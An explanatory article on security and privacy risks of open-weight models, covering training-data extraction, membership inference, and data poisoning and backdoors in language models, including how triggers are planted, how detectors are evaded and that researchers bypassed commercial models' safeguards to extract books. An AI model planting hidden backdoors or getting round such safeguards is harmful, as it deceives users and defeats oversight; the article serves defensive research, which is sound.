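# Security and Privacy Risks of Openly Released Machine Learning Model Weights

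## What published weights give an attacker

An open-weight model is a machine learning model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output; a large language model has billions of them. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of well-known models. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights private and sell access through an interface. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model on their own hardware and examine every step of its computation. Researchers and companies use this access to study models and adapt them to new tasks. Attackers can use it to recover private information from the training data, to hide unwanted behaviour in a model that other people will run, or to find inputs that make a model fail. They can also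 attempt much of this through a paid interface, so the added risk of publishing weights depends on how much more attackers can do with the weights than with the interface alone.

### Weights, gradients and access

*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023), a survey of these attacks, uses a small face classifier as its running example. The model takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of several German politicians. A later revision of the paper adds example values. For a picture of Olaf Scholz, then Chancellor, the model returns 0.98 for Scholz, 0.01 each for Robert Habeck and Christian Lindner, and 0.00 for Angela Merkel. This list of probabilities is the prediction vector, and the name with the highest probability is the predicted label.

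The model computes p = f(x; θ), where x is the list of pixel values, θ the weights and p the prediction vector. A gradient lists how much a chosen output or error would change for a small change in each input value or each weight. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to θ to adjust the weights step by step until the error is small. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and use gradients with respect to x to change the input. The gradient of the probability of "Merkel" with respect to x shows, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise that probability.

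An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute every internal value and gradient, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Suppose the input is a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour values each, or 30,000 numbers. With the weights, backpropagation produces all 30,000 entries of the gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. Without them, the simplest substitute is to change one value slightly, query the model again, note the difference, and repeat for every value. One gradient then takes 30,001 queries, and an attack usually needs many gradients. If the interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, the target class may read 0.00 before and after every change, so the attacker learns nothing from the queries. An interface that returns only a label reveals even less.

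An attacker without the weights can reduce the work by estimating the gradient from random changes to many pixels at once, or by training a substitute model on the target model's answers and using the substitute's gradients. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite attacks that need only the prediction vector and others that need only the label. Withholding the weights therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

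Besides gradients, published weights give an attacker a private copy of the model, which requires no account, has no query limit and leaves no record with the developer. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of open language models, points out that the developer can neither force such a copy to filter its outputs nor withdraw it after finding a flaw. Published weights also expose products that use the model as a component. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, processes its users' prompts with a text encoder taken from CLIP, an earlier model with published weights. An attacker can download such a component, look for weaknesses in it and then try them on a product that contains it.

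### What "open" models leave closed

Hintersdorf and colleagues call their subject "open-source" models. In slides for an October 2023 talk, they define open-source machine learning as developing and sharing algorithms, models, data and software under licences that let others view, modify and distribute "the underlying source code or model weights". Because of the "or", the definition includes models whose developers publish the weights and little else. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, treats "open-weight" as the most precise term because it covers any downloadable weights, regardless of the licence or what else the developer discloses.

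Zingg and colleagues separate three things that a developer can publish:

- Open weights let anyone host, inspect and adapt the trained model.
- Open data means that the developer discloses all or most of the material from every stage of training, or identifies it precisely enough for others to reconstruct it.
- An open pipeline includes at least the code and documentation for processing the data and for training, evaluating and running the model.

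Most of the best-known open models come with only their weights open. Examples in a list that Zingg and colleagues compiled in October 2026 include Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3. Models with open weights, data and pipeline come mostly from research groups and public projects, such as OLMo from the institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is also in this group, although Nvidia held back some of the data. The list has no notable example of a model with closed weights but open data or an open pipeline.

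Downloads have moved in the same direction. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, models with open weights but undisclosed data were downloaded more than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Downloads are an imperfect proxy for use, because automated software fetches some old models repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues reduced this distortion by counting at most one download of a model per user per day and, when measuring trends, only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

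If a developer does not disclose a model's training data, people cannot check whether it includes their medical records or photographs, and companies cannot search it for material that someone planted there. Publishing the dataset would leave little for a privacy attack to recover, so Hintersdorf and colleagues expect public weights to help such attacks most when the training set stays private.

Publishing the training data would solve only part of the problem. A user can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer distributes. Zingg and colleagues found no practical equivalent for language models. Retraining a large model costs too much for almost anyone, and two training runs on the same data with the same code will almost certainly produce different weights. Cryptographic and other proofs of honest training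 are still too fragile, too expensive or limited to small models of about a billion weights. Even the user of a fully open model therefore has to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published weights.

Published weights also give defenders some tools. A customer of a closed model can test its behaviour, repeat benchmarks and look for signs that the provider has swapped one model for another. Someone who downloads a model can also compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the developer published, and search the weights, internal activations and gradients for signs of tampering.

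### The 2023 overview

Dominik Hintersdorf, Lukas Struppek and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt posted *Balancing Transparency and Risk* as a preprint in August 2023. Hintersdorf and Struppek were doctoral students working on the security and privacy of deep learning. The talk followed on 25 October, during the week of the AISoLA conference in Crete, and in December the two students wrote a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A revised version appeared in the conference's volume of selected papers, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), which was published online in November 2024.

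The revision does not change the argument. It replaces GPT-3 and Bard with GPT-4 and Gemini as examples of closed models, and closes with a call for interdisciplinary research on the trade-off between transparency and security. Hintersdorf and colleagues also now give a basis for their selection of attacks, describing them as the most prominent "in accordance with" Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI guidance is *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023), which introduces developers to the most relevant attacks on machine learning systems and possible defences. BSI does not present it as comprehensive.

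Both versions are surveys. Hintersdorf and colleagues ran no experiments for them and drew on published work, including several attacks of their own design. They sort the dangers with three definitions:

- *Safety* is robustness against malfunctions that no malicious outsider has caused. A safe autonomous car drives reliably in any weather.
- *Security* is robustness against intentional attacks. An attacker might alter street signs to make the car crash.
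- *Privacy* concerns access to private information about a model and its training data. A model that preserves privacy does not disclose sensitive information from its training to users or attackers.

These definitions distinguish security from safety by the presence of an attacker. The slides instead define safety as the prevention of harm to people, property or the environment. Under that definition, the crash caused by an altered sign is also a safety failure. The paper surveys attacks on security and privacy, and does not cover safety in its own narrower sense.

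The overview also leaves out misuse, in which the person who downloads a model does harm with it, for example by retraining it to answer requests that its developer had taught it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes misuse a separate category for generative models. Much of the later argument over open weights concerns this kind of harm, so a verdict based only on the attacks in the overview covers only part of the risk.

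### The argument and its unmeasured premise

Hintersdorf and colleagues do not lay out their case formally, but it has four steps:

1. Publishing a model tells attackers its architecture, its weights and how its developer trained it.
2. Attackers can carry out every attack in the survey "to some extent" without full access, but the attacks then become "inherently more difficult".
3. Open models therefore carry a greater security and privacy risk than closed ones.
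4. The benefits of openness nonetheless outweigh the drawbacks, "particularly" for large language models and image generators, so developers should continue to publish.

Attackers know more about some open models than others. The developers of OLMo and Pythia publish the models' training procedures. Alibaba and Meta release weights and architecture without the full training pipeline, so an attacker who downloads Qwen 3 or Llama 4 has to work from those.

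The overview gives no figure for how much harder attacks become without the weights. A researcher could measure the difference by running an attack on the same model with the weights and then through an interface like those that companies sell, using the same budget of time and money, and comparing the success rates. If the attack worked 90% of the time with the weights and 85% without them, publication would add little. If it worked only 2% of the time without them, publication would add a great deal. Attacks would be more difficult without full access in both cases, so knowing only that they are more difficult does not establish the marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what attackers could already do without them.

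The overview itself suggests that this difference varies from attack to attack. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that language models can leak memorised training text through an interface as well as from a downloaded copy. For membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data, they see an advantage in white-box access because the attacker can observe the model's internal activations. They write in the preprint that researchers "usually" assume full access when reconstructing training data by model inversion, and they changed "usually" to "often" in the revision.

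Data poisoning benefits least from published weights, because the attacker plants manipulated examples before the weights exist. But once a poisoned model is released, many people may build on it without being able to inspect its training data. Zingg and colleagues also note that a third party can tamper with published weights and pass off the altered copy as the original.

Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude with a judgement, saying they "firmly believe" that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. They list both without estimating the size of either. They also don't explain why they single out large models, though their abstract suggests a reason. Training such models takes so many resources that only a few developers do it, and a wide range of applications depends on the models those developers release.

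The table below sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life cycle and the attacker's access, which are criteria that Vassilev and colleagues also use.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | When the attacker acts | What access helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Features of the training data, such as a recognisable face | After training | Weights, which supply gradients |
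| Extraction of memorised data | Text or images from the training data, nearly unchanged | After training | Queries alone can work; a private copy removes limits on their number |
| Membership inference | To know whether a given record was in the training data | After training | A candidate record and the model's outputs; weights add internal activations |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Changed behaviour, often hidden until a chosen trigger appears | Before or during training, or afterwards by altering published weights | Control over some training data, or a copy of the weights to alter and redistribute |
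| Adversarial examples | A wrong answer from an unmodified model | After training | Weights, which supply gradients; prediction vectors or labels also work, usually at greater cost |

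## Recovering training data from a model

An attacker can use a trained model to learn about its training data in several ways, which differ in what the attacker starts with and what they find out:

- In *model inversion*, the attacker searches for inputs that the model strongly assigns to a chosen class. They start with a class label, such as a person's name, and a collection of public images of the same general kind. They learn features of the training images for that class, such as what the person looks like.
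- *Memorisation* is a model's retention of training examples closely enough to reproduce them. The attacker prompts the model, often with the opening words of a passage, and gets back the passage itself.
- In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a complete record and learns only whether it was in the training data.

### Model inversion

Suppose an attacker has the weights of the face classifier described earlier and wants to know what Olaf Scholz looks like. Changing pixels freely to raise the probability of "Scholz" tends to produce meaningless patterns. Most current attacks therefore search only among the pictures that an image generator can make. The generator, G, turns a list of numbers called a latent vector, w, into a realistic face, and the attacker can train it on public photographs of other people. The attack looks for the w that minimises

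−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L(w)

Here P(y | G(w)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class y for the generated image. With natural logarithms, the first term is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. L(w) is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. At each step the attacker generates a face, runs the classifier on it, and adjusts w using the gradient, which the attacker can compute from the weights.

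Hintersdorf and colleagues imagine an attacker inverting a published classifier of hair or eye colour to reveal the people in its training data. This would be harder than in the usual experiments on faces, where each class is one person, because a class such as "brown hair" covers many people and the formula guiding the search does not favour any one of them.

Researchers usually count a reconstructed face as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, also identifies it as the target. Several attacks score above 90% on this test. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-scored 27 set-ups using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images. They showed it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether all showed the same person. The success rate of the Plug & Play attack (Struppek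 and colleagues, 2022) against ResNet18, a standard image classifier, fell from 91.39% to 28.37%. With Gemini's scoring, no attack reached 80% in any set-up.

The table gives some of the results. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains faces from the photo site Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art. In rows that list CelebA twice, the generator was trained on photographs of people outside the private set.

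| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's images | Success, old test | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |

The success of these attacks depends heavily on the attacker's own images. PLG-MI did much better when its generator was trained on photographs from the same source as the private ones, but a real attacker may not have such photographs. With a generator trained on art, IF-GMI almost never produced a recognisable likeness, yet the old test passed 72.50% of its images.

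The old test failed because the search rewards any image to which the classifier gives a high probability, even one that does not resemble the person. Such an image is a kind of adversarial example (see the next section), and it often misleads other models trained on the same data. Ho and colleagues demonstrated this with reconstructions that did not show the target. In one set-up, the second classifier accepted 89.04% of them, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of other people with randomly assigned names.

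Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. Ho and colleagues asked four people to judge 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. In another comparison in the paper, its false acceptance rate was 15.13%, against 43.70% for the old test. If these error rates applied to the Plug & Play result, the true success rate would be roughly 8% to 17% instead of 28%. This correction is rough because the 215 images came from ten different set-ups and exclude the cases that people found hard to judge.

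Ho and colleagues also evaluated an attack that uses only the predicted label. It succeeded 72.91% of the time against a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA. Three white-box attacks on the same type of classifier and dataset succeeded between 69.53% and 79.93% of the time with a CelebA generator, and between 38.07% and 55.27% with an FFHQ generator. Withholding the weights therefore did not prevent successful inversion in this case. The comparison is not controlled, because Ho and colleagues do not state which public images the label-only attack used or how many queries it needed. Access to the weights may save an attacker much effort even where it adds little to the final success rate.

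### Memorised text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the text in the training data, sometimes so much that the model reproduces a passage word for word. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a model that completes the words "My social security number" with a real person's number. Such leaks can happen by accident or through an attack.

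Published weights let researchers measure memorisation precisely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50:

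p = P(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉)

Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tested books published after the models were trained, and found nothing extractable except copyright notices and popular quotations. Someone with the weights can calculate p by running the model once on the passage. Someone who could only read the model's answers would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see a passage with p = 0.1% once.

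Most of the models memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, but the proportion varied widely between books. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, even counting passages with p of at least 1%. Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama the first few words of *Harry Potter* and generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and requires control over how the model generates text.

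Closed models also leak books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, with a newly published novel as a control. They supplied the opening of each book, repeatedly asked for more, and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

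These results are atypical. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. The runs on the control novel recovered nothing. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so the four models cannot be ranked by these percentages.

Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledged that models can leak training data through an interface. These leaks can extend to almost an entire book, so keeping weights private is not a reliable defence. Closed access did make extraction more laborious, because Ahmed and colleagues could not see probabilities or use beam search, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. But a refusal does not remove the text from the model, and a more intensive procedure recovered more from GPT-4.1. The two studies used different models, so their results do not measure the marginal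 risk of releasing weights.

Both studies also concern books, many of them famous and widely quoted online. A medical record or social security number may appear only once in the training data, and neither study measured how often models reproduce such material.

Publishing weights may add a legal risk for developers. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a court treats a model as a copy of a book it has memorised, every download could count as distributing that copy. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. US courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself an infringing work, but a German court found that text memorised in OpenAI's models can be an infringing copy. OpenAI appealed the ruling.

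### Membership inference

Hintersdorf and colleagues illustrate membership inference with a hospital that trains a model on patient records to predict cancer. They write that an attacker who has someone's data and finds that it was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there and has or had cancer. The conclusion about cancer follows only if every training record came from a cancer patient. But a model that predicts cancer also needs examples of people without it, so membership reveals only that the person was a patient.

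The simplest attack uses the loss, a measure of the model's error on a record. Models usually make smaller errors on records from their training data, but some records are easy for any model. Better attacks therefore check whether the loss is lower than it would be for a model trained without the record. If such models usually give the record's correct label a probability of 60%, and the target model gives it 99%, the record was probably in the training set.

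Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the weights add nothing to the best possible attack of this kind. Their proof assumes that training on records z₁ to zₙ produces weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

where ℓ is the loss and T reflects the randomness of training. Under this assumption, any two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. To test whether z₁ was in the training set, the attacker compares how likely the observed weights are with and without it. The losses on the other records cancel out, which leaves the score

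(τ(z₁) − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T

where τ(z₁) is, roughly, the typical loss on z₁ among models that never trained on it. A positive score is evidence of membership. The only part that depends on the target model is its loss on z₁, and an attacker can calculate this from the probability that an interface returns for the correct label. The result does not cover interfaces that return only a label.

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that the assumption fails for ordinary training. Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in steps of finite size based on small random batches of data. The probability that training ends with particular weights then also depends on how sharply the loss curves around them, so the best attack needs the weights. The proof assumes, among other things, that leaving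 out one record does not change the curvature.

Suri and colleagues derived an attack that uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. The attack estimates how strongly the candidate record would have moved the weights during training, and whether the other records moved them in the same direction. They compared it with LiRA, the strongest black-box method in their main tests, in which the attacker trains many reference models with and without the record.

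On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, the white-box attack identified 7.52% of members and LiRA identified 0.98%, with each method wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. At the same false-alarm rate, the differences were much smaller on two image datasets. The white-box attack identified 0.89% of members on pictures of clothing and 0.51% on handwritten digits, while LiRA identified 0.63% on both.

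The white-box attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other training record. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, it found 19.09% of members with this knowledge, 4.17% when the attacker knew 90% of the other records, and 1.59% when they knew 80%. LiRA, which needs neither the other records nor the weights, found 2.79%, so an attacker who knew only 80% of the records would have done better with LiRA. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Suri and colleagues present the method as a way for developers and auditors to check for leaks, not as a practical attack.

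Suri and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr in which an attack that used the model's internal activations did not do significantly better than a black-box attack based on the loss. Hintersdorf and colleagues expected the activations to help the attacker.

Membership inference also becomes less reliable when members are rare among the candidates. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) assumes that one candidate in ten is a member and requires at least 95% of flagged records to be members. If the attacker on Purchase-100 had 10,000 members and 90,000 non-members, each method would raise 90 false alarms. About 89% of the records flagged by the white-box attack and 52% of those flagged by LiRA would be members, so neither would meet the 95% standard.

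According to studies cited by Jebreel and colleagues, attacks that test whether a record was in the training data barely beat random guessing on large models trained on big, varied datasets. They work better on models that fit their training data too closely, which is more likely when the dataset is small. In Suri and colleagues' experiments, LiRA's detection rate on Purchase-100 rose from 0.98% to 2.79% when the models were trained on a smaller version of the dataset. This suggests that if a hospital further trained (fine-tuned) an open model on a few thousand patient files and published the result, it would expose its patients to more risk than the original developer exposed the writer of any one web page.

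### Defences before release

Since the publisher of an open-weight model cannot filter the outputs of downloaded copies, it has to protect the training data before release.

One measure is deduplication, which means removing repeated material from the training data. Cooper and colleagues list it among the training choices that strongly affect memorisation. The developer has to search the entire dataset for copies and near-copies, and may still miss a quotation that appears in many otherwise different documents. Developers can also remove personal data such as telephone numbers and medical details, but automated filters miss some of it and delete some harmless text. Removing personal data cannot protect a face classifier, which needs photographs of the people it must recognise.

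Changes to training can make model inversion harder. Ho and colleagues tested several such changes on a face classifier. Without them, the classifier was 94.86% accurate and the Plug & Play attack succeeded 28.68% of the time, as judged by Gemini. Negative label smoothing, a defence from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting that alters the target probabilities used in training, reduced the attack's success rate to 10.54% and the classifier's accuracy to 92.21%. Removing some of the shortcut connections between the classifier's layers, in a two-stage training procedure, reduced the success rate to 18.44% and accuracy to 94.16%.

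Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the probability that training produces particular weights. A smaller ε means a stricter limit. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that if an attacker initially believes a record has probability λ of being in the training set, the attack can raise that probability to at most λ + ε/4. An attacker starting from 50% could reach at most 50.25% if ε is 0.01, and 75% if ε is 1. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights and every other training record, both of which the attack by Suri and colleagues requires.

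Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on a training update and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify this loss of accuracy in most cases. Their argument concerns classifiers, so it does not settle whether the loss is worthwhile for language models that can reproduce private text. Differential privacy's guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If the same private letter appears in a thousand documents, limiting each document's influence may not prevent the model from memorising the letter, so the developer still needs to remove the duplicates.

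## Backdoors and adversarial examples

The attacks described so far extract information from a model. Other attacks make it give wrong or harmful answers. For example, if the face classifier controlled a locked door, an attacker could use several methods to make it identify a stranger as Angela Merkel and let them in.

An attacker can change a model that someone else is training by adding harmful examples, such as mislabelled photographs, to the training data. This is called data poisoning. It may give the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Poisoning can instead make the model worse at everything, and an attacker who has the weights can create a backdoor by editing them directly. If nobody has tampered with the model and the attacker has only altered its input, such as a picture shown to a camera, that input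 is an adversarial example.

A model file can also carry malicious code. Files in Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, can run commands on any computer that loads them. This is ordinary malware, and it works even if the model never makes a prediction. Formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and labels.

### How poisoning creates a backdoor

Hintersdorf and colleagues use a white square as an example of a trigger. The attacker adds the square to a small number of training photographs and labels them all "Merkel". Trained on these and ordinary photographs, the model learns to recognise faces and also to output "Merkel" whenever the square appears. For a normal photograph of Olaf Scholz, it returns 0.98 for Scholz, but with the square added, it returns 1.00 for Merkel. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changes, so testing the model on them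 does not reveal the backdoor.

Research on text-to-image models has shown that small changes to a model can install several backdoors at once, each triggered by a single character or word. The character can be a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one, so a user who pastes a prompt from a website may not notice it. The model might then produce offensive pictures in response to a harmless request.

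According to the overview, an attacker needs to poison less than 10% of the training set for many applications, but 10% of a large language model's training set would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs far less. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

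The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, whereas 10% of that data would have been 26 billion tokens. The two figures are consistent because the overview gives only an upper limit. But a percentage is a poor measure of how hard the attack is if the number of documents needed stays the same while the dataset grows more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the documents in a larger dataset.

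Producing gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that getting any poisoned text into a developer's dataset is harder for attackers than writing enough of it, since someone who controls one page in the dataset can make that page longer.

Later training can also weaken the effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German gradually became less reliable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a related result for poisoning without a trigger, in which comments planted in public discussions made small models (up to 1.3 billion weights) favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model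 into an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

### Altered copies and file hashes

Closed models can have backdoors too. Their developers also train on text from the public web, and their customers cannot inspect the weights. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

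Publishing the weights also lets anyone download a model, alter it and upload the result as if it were the original. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Microsoft's Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 of 2.8 billion, to make the model produce a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position tested.

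Eight prompts are a small sample, and only one of the six altered models that Tanveer compared with their originals, Phi-2, stayed within the study's limit for changes on the reference prompts. The altered Phi-4-mini was far worse at predicting ordinary text, which a user would soon notice.

Users can detect an altered copy of a model with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so if the hash of a downloaded file matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file. But an attacker can publish a matching hash beside an altered model, so the user has to get the hash from a trusted source or check a digital signature. A matching hash also does not show how the model behaves. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the official file contains the backdoor and passes the check.

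Hashes are of little use for the many legitimate variants of a model, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions, because these are meant to differ from the original. A user has to trust whoever made the variant or check it for backdoors.

### Searching for a backdoor

The change to Phi-2 was easy to find by comparing the model with a trusted original. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed, and the most altered row scored 226 standard deviations above the average. The test flags anything above 3. However, a high score does not show that a change is malicious. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, a model with a backdoor from poisoned data scored 14.64 and a harmless fine-tuned model scored 14.08.

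Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original. It tries unusual tokens as triggers, examines the model's internal activations and searches the output for suspicious requests, such as an attempt to run a program. Among 22 models, it identified four of the five with backdoors. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the 22. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on some of these models, so it may perform worse on new ones.

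Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, because fine-tuning amplifies some tokens even without a backdoor. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models.

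Khilar then tried to defeat the method by making the attacker's training also penalise a high score on the test. The method failed on both backdoors tried at every strength of the penalty, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A defender who publishes a detection method therefore also tells attackers what to avoid. Khilar's tests provide little evidence about models with much more than a billion weights, where searching for backdoors is harder. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions,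 but it takes much more computation. Removing a known backdoor completely without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem.

Some methods of detecting backdoors need only queries, so customers of closed models can use them too. One feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt, in the hope that the text will drift towards the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this with 20 starting prompts on each of six fine-tuned models with backdoors. The share of prompts that led to the trigger within ten steps ranged from none for Gemma 3 to half for Qwen 3.

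Another method relies on memorisation. A model that has learned a backdoor from poisoned documents may repeat parts of them when it generates text freely. In Tanveer's test, 31 of 39 outputs from one poisoned model contained the hidden response, although none contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a weaker result for a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, with only one of 512 outputs having anything to do with it. The method also found nothing in a model that had no poisoned documents to memorise because Tanveer had edited its weights directly.

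Researchers made most of the models in these tests themselves, so results may differ on models that people download. *SecurityNet* (2024), a study of 910 public image classifiers, found that the performance of backdoor detection and of several attacks can vary significantly between public models and those researchers train for their own experiments.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Some backdoors would escape any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier that works well but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change a few minor details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

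Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of backdoor construction, one of which uses digital signatures and can be applied to any model. Someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover people who have the weights, so publishing them could help expose such a backdoor.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers two simple types of model, each with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable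 Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an ordinary pretrained model does not meet this condition.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not amplify or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Inspecting the weights would barely help anyone, even with unlimited computing power, tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The paper also describes a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in one of the 2022 constructions. An outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so that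 backdoor gives its owner no special power.

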